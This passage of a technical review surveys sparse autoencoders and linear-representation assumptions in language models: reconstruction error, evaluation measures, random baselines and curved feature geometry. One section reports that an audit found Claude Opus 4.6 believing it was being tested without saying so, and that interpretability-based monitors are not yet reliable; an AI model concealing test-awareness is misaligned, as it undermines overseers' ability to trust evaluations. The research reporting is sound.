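Most SAEs allow only nonnegative strengths, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs two opposite dictionary directions. Dorrell proves that, for one-dimensional data and a small L1 penalty, the best code uses such a pair if the quantity is active more than half the time. Otherwise, the best code uses a single direction.

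In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) let each learned concept take either sign and kept the gated design that avoids shrinkage. They compared SAEs with 16,384 signed concepts to gated SAEs with 32,768 nonnegative concepts, at three places in each of two language models. With 64 concepts active at once, the share of all concepts that never activated was 35 to 82 percentage points lower in the signed SAEs. The signed SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well in three of the six cases and nearly as well in the others. With 32,768 signed concepts, training sometimes failed badly at one of the six places, but setting the thresholds differently prevented this.

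The SAE can make these savings without finding pairs of opposites. In a blind review, reviewers could rarely name opposite meanings for the positive and negative sides of a learned concept, and many pairs may be unrelated concepts sharing a direction. However, changing the sign of one learned concept moved the model's output in opposite directions, which pairs of "opposite" nonnegative concepts did not do. The earlier evidence is also mixed. Signed codes made training runs more consistent for Nelson and colleagues, but they removed uniqueness in the colour example and brought absent concepts into SpLiCE's codes. Signed codes also do not reduce absorption, because the saving in the "short" example involves only positive strengths.

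Group penalties charge for sets of strengths together. Chanin and colleagues suggested them in *A is for Absorption* as a possible way to reduce absorption but did not test them. For a general concept with strength g and a specific one with strength s, a simple hierarchical version is

√(g² + s²) + |s|.

The true code for "short", (1, 1), has a penalty of 2.41, and the fully absorbing code, (0, 1.41), has a penalty of 2.83, so this penalty reverses their ranking. Some absorption remains, because the exact solution with the lowest penalty on the path described by Shi and colleagues lies between these two codes, with about 31% of the general concept's contribution transferred to the specific direction. The analyst also has to specify in advance which concept belongs under which, and this is usually unknown in an unlabelled dictionary.

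## What decompositions of real models recover and what they miss

Because the true concepts of a language model are unknown, researchers measure how well a reconstruction can replace the activation and how useful the learned concepts are for other tasks. These measures can give conflicting results, and largely random dictionaries score highly on several of them.

### The usual measures

*Explained variance* compares the residual with the activation's variation around its mean:

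1 − E‖y − ŷ‖² / E‖y − ȳ‖²,

where ŷ is the reconstruction, ȳ is the mean activation and E is the average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0.

Variance explained counts errors in every direction equally, although the network's later layers may depend on some directions far more than others. Suppose an activation is (10a, b), where a and b are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next layer uses only the sign of b. A reconstruction that keeps only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance but loses the sign of b, while one that keeps only the second explains 1% and leaves the next layer's output unchanged.

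The increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation directly measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Many papers convert this increase into "loss recovered", the percentage of the damage from deleting the activation that the reconstruction avoids. This percentage can make an SAE look better than it is, because deletion does so much damage. If the original loss is 2, and it rises to 13 with deletion but only to 3 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 91% of the loss. But an increase of 1 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, only about 37% of its former probability. Even an increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

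Loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, so a reconstruction could leave the loss unchanged while changing the probabilities of all the other tokens. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original and altered predictions detects this because it compares the whole distributions.

Other measures test the learned concepts. *Sparse probing* measures how accurately one or a few concepts predict a label, such as whether a review is positive. Intervention tests measure how the output changes when the strengths of some concepts are changed. In the RAVEL benchmark, the analyst replaces part of the code for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French.

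Shi and colleagues rank such evidence by which of six claims it supports. The lowest claim is that the activation contains a concept, and the highest explains the network's computation. Probing supports a claim near the bottom, and claims near the top require interventions.

### Whether the errors are worse than random

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstruction errors in GPT-2 Small do more damage than random errors of the same length, so the residual is not harmless noise. Using about 2 million tokens, he compared each activation's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, in every layer of the residual stream. The gap remained after correcting for shrinkage. It also remained when he changed a single token instead of all of them, so it can't be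 explained by errors accumulating across the text.

Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error, but many others did far more. Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens had a large gap between the two, but tokens with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in others. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

His baseline may have been too easy, however. A random direction in 768 dimensions lies mostly in directions along which activations hardly vary, and the network may largely ignore those. For a small error δ, the KL divergence is approximately

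½δᵀFδ,

where the matrix F describes how strongly the predictions respond to each direction. Suppose that both the variation in the activations and the network's sensitivity are spread evenly over the same p of the m dimensions. An error that varies as the activations do then has m/p times the effect of an error spread over all m. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, a p between about 170 and 350 would reproduce the whole gap.

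Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They used the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, or the difference between two real activations from other texts. Neither included the activation under test, which matters because subtracting part of that activation is especially harmful. These errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's, though this varied considerably between layers. In layer 6, the damage was almost exactly the same.

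Under the linear mixing model, the difference between two activations is itself a combination of concept directions. This explains most of why SAE errors do much more harm than unstructured noise, but it doesn't reduce the harm, which is roughly what adding and removing real concepts would cause.

In the same experiments, *end-to-end* SAEs, which train on the model's predictions instead of on reconstruction alone, had large squared reconstruction errors but changed the predictions little. Lee and Heimersheim expected the concept directions from these SAEs to influence the output especially strongly, but they had no more influence than the directions from ordinary SAEs.

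### The predictable part of the residual

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) lists several possible reasons for the remaining error: poor training, too few active concepts, a dense part of the signal that SAEs have trouble learning, and a mistake in the basic assumptions. Engels and colleagues tried to separate some of these by splitting the error in two. The *linear error* is the part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and the *nonlinear error* is the rest. On average, each accounted for about half of the total.

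They fitted the linear function on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, so it could not score well by memorising. It also did more than correct for shrinkage. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the function had only corrected for this, the cosine between the predicted residual and the activation would have been near 1, and it was about 0.5.

In the middle layers of Gemma 2, with the number of active concepts held at about 60, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error at a nearly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers, larger dictionaries also reduced the nonlinear error somewhat. Allowing more active concepts reduced it too. Larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so rescaling a small SAE's error on a token predicts much of a large one's.

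Engels and colleagues interpret the linear error as containing the concepts that the dictionary has yet to learn. Three tests bear on this:

- The squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer missing concepts. The squared length of the activation itself was almost perfectly predictable.
- A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. Its concepts were also about 5 percentage points harder to describe.
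- Adding either part back to the reconstruction repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

The third result matters most for anyone who hopes to ignore the remainder, because it means the model uses information in the nonlinear error. The differences in the second test are small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the nonlinear error's variance, so the split does not cleanly separate undiscovered concepts from everything else.

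Replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, while keeping the same dictionary and number of active concepts, lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The one-pass encoder is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the nonlinear error, although a faulty dictionary would limit both methods. SAE reconstructions from earlier parts of the network helped more, predicting 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error in the one SAE that Engels and colleagues tested. Nonlinear structure in the activations themselves could also cause this error (see "Where linear mixing fails").

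### Replacing several layers

Most published scores come from replacing one layer at a time. An explanation of the whole network needs a decomposition at every layer, and each one receives activations that the earlier replacements have already altered. If Jₗ is the matrix by which layer l transforms a small error, and eₗ₊₁ is the new error from the next reconstruction, the total error follows

δₗ₊₁ = Jₗδₗ + eₗ₊₁.

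Suppose every reconstruction in a 26-layer model has an error equal to 1% of the activation's squared length, and the layers pass errors on unchanged. If the errors are independent, their squared lengths add up to about 26% of the activation's squared length. If they all point the same way, their lengths, each 10% of the activation's, add instead, and the total error is 2.6 times as long as the activation.

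Errors can also build up more slowly. When two successive dictionaries lack the same concept, the first replacement removes it and the second has nothing left to remove. Later layers may also damp an error. Gurnee found that the same tokens tend to be damaged in many layers, which suggests that the harm is concentrated but does not show whether the errors point in the same direction.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic measured the combined effect of errors across layers. They used *cross-layer transcoders*, sparse networks that learn to imitate the outputs of a model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between attention layers. When their largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, they added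 the transcoder's errors back as fixed corrections. This restores the original output exactly, but it leaves the corrections themselves unexplained.

### How much small changes alter the code

Noise amplification in an SAE is the length of the change in the code when a small error δ is added to the activation, divided by the length of δ. As long as no concept switches on or off, the code changes by W_Sδ, where W_S contains the encoder rows of the active concepts, so the amplification is at most the largest singular value of W_S.

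JumpReLU and TopK encoders add a second kind of sensitivity because they switch concepts on and off abruptly, which a ReLU encoder does not. With JumpReLU, even a tiny error can push a reading across its threshold θ, which changes the code by θ. With TopK, a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied concepts of strength t the encoder keeps, which moves the code by √2·t.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many concepts switch when the input changes slightly. They had a language model write 50 versions of a short text, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and compared the most active concepts before and after the replacement.

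| Model and dictionary size | Overlap of active concepts after one synonym |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% |

So about 30% of the active concepts changed even though the meaning barely did. The larger dictionary was slightly less stable in both Gemma models, which would make sense if it contains more similar directions that can substitute for one another. The same swaps never switched off the five strongest concepts, so the changes must have been among weaker ones, and an analyst who reads only the top of the list would notice little of them.

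This is an imperfect measurement of noise amplification, because a synonym also changes the activation, and the overlap figures do not include the size of that change. Some of the new concepts may correctly describe a difference between the two words. To check whether the model's own representation had changed, Li and colleagues trained linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a news headline was about business. Even after word replacements chosen to disrupt the code, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The activation still contained the broad content, but it may have changed greatly in directions that the probes did not measure.

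The network may also be less sensitive than the code to small changes in an activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that small changes barely affected GPT-2's predictions, and that the effect grew steadily only once the changes exceeded a certain size. Below that size, a code could lose and gain concepts while the model's behaviour stayed almost the same.

### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked how well an SAE would score if it had learned little. They began with artificial 100-dimensional activations made from 3,200 known concepts, with 20 active on average. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active concepts.

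When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest readings in a whole batch and so lets the number of active concepts vary between activations, recovered 3 of the 3,200. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the explained variance was about 71%. TopK then recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all among the most frequent.

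The high explained variance is less surprising given how crowded the space is. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best-matching direction for a given activation typically captures about an eighth of its squared length, and the SAE can choose 19 more. The test is also hard. The scaling formula k ln(n/k) for sparse optimisation gives about 102 dimensions here, before any constant factor, so the problem is near the limit of what can be recovered. But TopK's success shows that at least the equally common concepts were learnable.

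Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with parts of each SAE frozen. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder's. A third, *soft-frozen* version let each decoder direction move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
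| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Descriptions and probes would score 0.5 by guessing. The soft-frozen concepts often had clear meanings, such as expressions for future events and deadlines.

The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because the soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal while staying "near" its random start. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, which is enough for one that starts perpendicular to a concept to reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. The random component that remains may do little harm, because it is nearly perpendicular to most other directions.

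The fully frozen versions are the stricter control, and they did worse. With 160 active concepts, freezing the decoder of a JumpReLU SAE lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. On RAVEL, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. It matched full training only in probing, where both scored 0.70 at 225 active concepts. But its encoder was still trained, and probing uses only the encoder's output. Across repeated comparisons, full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing.

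Trained SAEs have therefore learned something, but an absolute score of 0.7 in probing or editing is a poor measure of how much. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs, and recommend reporting the frozen baselines alongside any new design. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly argues for comparing every stability score with that of random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between separately trained dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

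In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the concepts these SAEs learned scored about as well as those from SAEs trained on trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing from text, so a high-scoring description doesn't prove that the network computes the concept described.

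The best defence of SAEs against this control is that a random network still receives structured input. Each word enters as its own vector, and random layers preserve many of the differences between words. An SAE that finds a direction for a particular word has found something real in the activations, even though training did not put it there. The control is therefore most troubling for concepts tied to single words, and less troubling for concepts that depend on the meaning of a passage. Average description scores do not separate these two kinds of concept.

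### Tests on practical tasks

If SAEs separate activations into real concepts, they should make some practical tasks easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested this by comparing probes on SAE codes with probes on raw activations across 113 classification datasets. It used conditions where separated concepts should help: few training examples, rare classes, mislabelled examples, and test data that differed from the training data.

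SAE probes performed best on some individual datasets, but with enough datasets, any reasonable method will do so on some of them by luck. The fairer test was whether SAE probes would help an analyst who already chose among several standard methods by validation accuracy. Adding them to the choice gave no consistent gain. SAEs also appeared to be good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods without SAEs later achieved similar results.

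This standard is arguably unfair to SAEs. A code is computed from the activation, so it cannot contain more information about the label, and a probe on the activation learns from labels that the SAE never saw. Matching such a probe would already be an achievement, and the iterative codes of Barin-Pacela and colleagues slightly outperformed it. The objection is weaker when labels are scarce, because an SAE that had isolated the right concept would reduce the task to finding one column, which should take only a few examples.

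In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds. Probes on a few SAE concepts fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the unfamiliar ones, which indicates that the residual contained some of the relevant information. Training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

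The strongest reply came from Kenny Peng and colleagues, also in 2025. They argued that the negative results concern known concepts, for which an analyst can collect labels and train a probe. SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label, which probes cannot do because they need labels first. This argument supports using SAEs to generate hypotheses, but it does not assure an analyst that nothing important is missing, since an undiscovered concept may be in the residual.

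### New priorities

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team would instead choose problems that matter directly for AI safety and measure progress by results on those problems.

Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is more optimistic. In October 2026, he argued that networks seem opaque mainly because researchers have used poor tools and too little imagination. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he reinterpreted a neuron that responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of pointed objects. With help from AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, up from 1.7% in 2023. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied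 that understanding part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron could play another role in combination with others. The residual left by a decomposition into learned concepts raises the same problem.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team made a change similar to Google DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons are partly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output, and incidents of unwanted behaviour need investigation now. These reasons would hold even if decomposition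 were going well, but Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description replaces the sparse code, so the method needs neither a dictionary nor a limit on the number of active concepts. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported these findings.

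Training still rewards only reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. A description could reconstruct the activation well and still be wrong about its content, just as an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

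## Where linear mixing fails

The model y = Dz + e makes three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

- The contributions of different concepts add up to the activation.
- Each concept has a single direction.
- The length of a contribution along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah admits that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* ran the first two together, and argues that addition matters far more. If some concepts need several dimensions, most interpretability methods can adapt with little change. If contributions do not add, even the meaning of a weight becomes unclear. Most of the known counterexamples contradict the second or third claim and leave addition intact. (Whether a fixed linear probe can read each concept is a further question, covered in "When sparsity makes the answer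 unique and stable".)

### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They define a set of dimensions as holding one *irreducible* concept if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split because they vary roughly independently, but a circle cannot be, because each coordinate restricts the other.

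"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped the directions of trained SAEs by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 for irreducibility. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively, and each formed a ring in calendar order.

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then moved the activation for the day to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. When they tried points inside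 and outside the circle, the answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

The model therefore doesn't represent the day of the week as distance along a single direction. The seven days could still be seven ordinary concepts, each with its own direction, unless the model also uses the points between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

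Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week and moved an activation along it at constant speed. When they did this at layer 2, the model's later activations and predictions hardly changed near each day's average but changed quickly in between. An earlier study found a smooth response, but it moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output, which left few layers that could turn gradual changes into abrupt ones.

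Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by about a minute. An equally large step outside the ring's plane, in the direction that separates "early" from "late", changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the ring's plane.

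Two further results support the linear model. When a sentence expressed more doubt about the day, the activation moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring, as it should if length measures strength. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre. In web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but Gupta and colleagues removed most of the scatter by subtracting the average over seven copies of each text that differed only in the day. The context had therefore added nearly the same vector whichever day followed.

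The staircase is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding the names of days from the predictions made the steps smaller, but did not remove them. There are also only seven weekdays, and a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently. Gupta and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Character counts on a curve

The clearest example of a curve is in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance.

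A linear regression on the activation predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but this does not show that the network represents the count along a single direction. A linear regression can predict a number almost as well when the activations lie on a curve as when they lie on a straight line.

A curve lets the activations for all counts have similar lengths. If the count were instead a length along one direction and neighbouring counts had to be a distance δ apart, the activation for 150 would need a component of about 150δ. A curve can also be rotated to line up with another. One attention head does this with the curves for the current count and the line width, leaving a small offset. The rotation raises the cosine between matching points from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1, so the head responds strongly when the line is almost full. With one dimension each, the head could only multiply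 the two numbers, and the product would not peak when the line is almost full.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly raised the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

A sparse dictionary first found the count, split across ten learned concepts. Each concept responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three were active at a time. Together they reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks at the ten concepts' directions. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar hill-shaped responses in open models, and that automatic descriptions of these concepts often miss their role in counting.

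### A circle covered by separate directions

A circle of radius 1 shows where such pieces come from. Suppose an activation can lie anywhere on the circle, and the dictionary has 12 directions, 30 degrees apart. With nonnegative strengths, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm uses the two nearest directions:

| Angle of the activation | Strength of the 0° direction | Strength of the 30° direction |
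|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 15° | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 30° | 0 | 1 |

Each strength rises and falls over a range of 60 degrees, so an analyst who looked at one column would see a concept for "angles near 30 degrees". An angle of 15 degrees at full intensity gives that concept a strength of 0.52, which the analyst might take to mean that the concept is half present.

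Two perpendicular directions with signed strengths would also reproduce the circle exactly. Engels and colleagues explain why an SAE avoids that solution: both directions would have to be active on nearly every input, and the sparsity penalty discourages this. With more directions, the penalty keeps falling:

| Directions | Average L1 norm, exact code | Average squared error, one active direction | Largest noise amplification, two neighbours |
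|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 12 | 1.02 | 0.023 | 2.7 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 | 5.4 |
| 48 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 10.8 |

There is no correct number of directions. A larger dictionary always fits slightly better, but its neighbouring directions are worse at separating noise from signal. The orientation of the dictionary is also arbitrary. Turning all 12 directions by 15 degrees gives an equally good dictionary, but an activation that had one active concept of strength 1 now has two of strength 0.52. Every direction in the first dictionary still has a cosine of 0.97 with one in the second, so comparing directions between training runs would show nearly perfect agreement.

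The angle is much more stable than the code. At 15 degrees, noise of 0.05 along the circle changes the strengths from (0.52, 0.52) to (0.42, 0.61), but the angle computed from both strengths moves by only 3 degrees. If only one direction may be active, the code jumps from one direction to the other at 15 degrees, as it did halfway between two directions of the pentagon.

Seven isolated weekdays are much easier to encode sparsely than a continuous ring. A dictionary with exactly those seven directions gives every input a code with an L1 norm of 1, which the triangle inequality shows is the minimum for any exact code. Sparse coding therefore has a natural answer for isolated points, but only an arbitrary one for a continuous ring.

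### Position stored as magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where a vector's length does not measure a concept's strength. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single vector forward, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks of every size from 48 to 1,024 units repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

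The researchers looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, and tested these subspaces by swapping in their contents from another sequence. This worked in all cases for networks with 1,024 units and in none for networks with 64. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens worked in 1% of cases with 64 units. The researchers noticed that the small networks gradually close their input gates as they read, so later tokens enter the vector at smaller scales. Swapping one token's vector for another's, at the scale for its position, gave the intended sequence 87% of the time. Without the learned scales, the success rate fell to 21%.

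Suppose the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the tokens A and B have perpendicular directions. The sequence A, B, A then gives

y = 1.01 d_A + 0.1 d_B.

Each token has one direction and the contributions add up, but a token's strength works like a decimal number whose digits mark positions in the sequence. A sparse code would find both directions but mislead an analyst into concluding that A is strong and B is weak, when the strengths encode position. A threshold of 0.05 would remove nothing, yet noise of 0.02 along d_A would hide whether A also came third. The network outputs the token with the largest contribution first, then subtracts that contribution to expose the next one. Csordás and colleagues call these layered encodings "onion" representations. Ordinary linear and nonlinear probes failed to decode the whole sequence at once.

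The equation y = Dz can formally describe this case with 270 columns, one for each combination of token and position. In the simplified example, the nine columns for each token are parallel, so their coherence is 1 and none of the uniqueness theorems apply. The answer is unique only because we know that each position holds exactly one token. In the trained networks, the scale also differs between coordinates, so the columns are not exactly parallel.

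This is a firm counterexample to the claim that networks use only linear representations, but it may have little relevance to language models. The task only requires recalling tokens in order, which suits a representation that must be decoded one token at a time. The larger networks also used a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues expect that transformers could learn something similar because they are also short of dimensions, but they did not test this.

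### Parents and children at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, predicted that the vector for a concept such as "bird" should be the vector for its broader category, "animal", plus a refinement at right angles to it. They reasoned that changing a bird into a fish should not change how likely it is to be an animal. They tested the prediction on 957 related concepts in Google's Gemma.

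The parent is at a right angle to the difference between child and parent, not to the child. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports average cosines of about 0.72 between child and parent, about 0 between the parent and the difference, and about −0.30 between the differences for two siblings.

This is compatible with linear mixing, since "animal" and "the refinement for bird" can be two columns of a dictionary, but it violates the assumptions that all directions are nearly perpendicular and that concepts occur independently. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested MP-SAE on artificial data with this geometry, which had 11 parent concepts, three of them with three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did worse than MP-SAE and tilted the children towards their parents, which is absorption. Matryoshka SAEs also did worse, but they made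 siblings point away from one another.

How much the right angles reveal about a language model is disputed. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that they appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. A short calculation shows how this can happen when a category's vector is the average over its words. Take 40 words with perpendicular vectors of length 1 and divide them at random into four groups of ten. Let p be the average of all 40 and c the average of one group. Then p·p = 1/40 and c·p = 1/40, so

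(c − p)·p = 0.

The meaningless group has a cosine of 0.5 with its "parent", and the differences for two groups have a cosine of −0.33. These signs match the pattern in real models, so a convincing test has to compare real categories with random ones of the same size.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but attribute it to the fact that words close in a taxonomy occur together more often. They prove that this alone makes the main axes of simple word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later, and they find the same order in Gemma's output vectors. The model therefore need not have a special mechanism for hierarchies. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the evidence of Park and colleagues is narrow, covering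 only single-token concepts and only the final layer that turns activations into predictions.

The table sets the four cases against the three claims.

| Case | Do contributions add up? | One direction per concept? | Does length measure strength? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Yes, approximately | One for each day, none for "day of the week" | Yes, as far as doubt about the day shows |
| Character counts | Consistent with the interventions | No, a curve in six dimensions | No, the place on the curve gives the count |
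| Small recurrent networks | Yes, approximately | One for each token, shared by all positions | No, length gives the position |
| Parents and children | Assumed | Yes, with a separate refinement for each child | Not tested |

### The reply that every point is a direction

Olah answers the multidimensional cases by arguing that each point on a curve defines a ray from the origin, and that moving along the ray changes only the intensity. On this view, every count, such as 42, has its own ray, and a multidimensional concept is a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. This is enough for an analyst who wants to study one property chosen in advance. The analyst can probe for the count 42, and can change the model's estimate by adding the difference between two rays, as in the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues.

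But under this reply, the set of concepts is no longer unique. Olah grants that there are infinitely many rays and that none is privileged. A finite dictionary can include only some of them, and in the circle example the choice was arbitrary. The order of the values is also lost, because a sparse code doesn't record that the concept for counts of 35 to 55 lies next to the one for 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues call the result a "complexity tax", since the description in pieces can be true but needs many more parts and interactions than the description as a curve.

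Olah suggested that finding midnight on Tuesday represented between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour treating the days as one continuous concept. Gupta and colleagues' results on clock times are evidence against treating weekdays this way. The approach does not work at all for the onion representations, because A in the first position and A in the third lie on the same ray.

### Groups of directions

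The mildest change to the linear model is to let a concept have several directions. The code for concept i becomes a short list of numbers zᵢ, its directions form a matrix Dᵢ, and the penalty counts whole groups:

½‖y − Σᵢ Dᵢzᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖.

For the circle, one group with two perpendicular directions has a penalty of 1 at every angle, so adding directions no longer lowers the penalty. Noise of 0.05 causes an error of at most 0.05 in the code, apart from shrinkage.

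The plane becomes unique, but the axes within it remain free, because rotating them changes neither the fit nor the penalty. This ambiguity is appropriate for a circle but harmful if a group contains two separate concepts, since the penalty does not favor separating them. Larger groups also use up more dimensions. By the same argument as for single directions, every code with k active groups of g dimensions is unique only if every set of 2k groups is independent, which requires 2kg ≤ m. In 4,096 dimensions, this allows at most 341 active groups of six dimensions, compared with 2,048 active single directions.

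Engels and colleagues instead clustered the SAE's directions into groups after training. This method needs no new training and recovers useful planes. A probe built on the SAE's weekday plane at layer 8 of Mistral also worked at layer 6, whereas a probe trained directly on layer 8 activations had almost no effect at layer 6. However, clustering also misses whatever the SAE missed, and it is unclear why the search found so few interpretable groups. Those it didn't find may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find.

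### Dictionaries of curves

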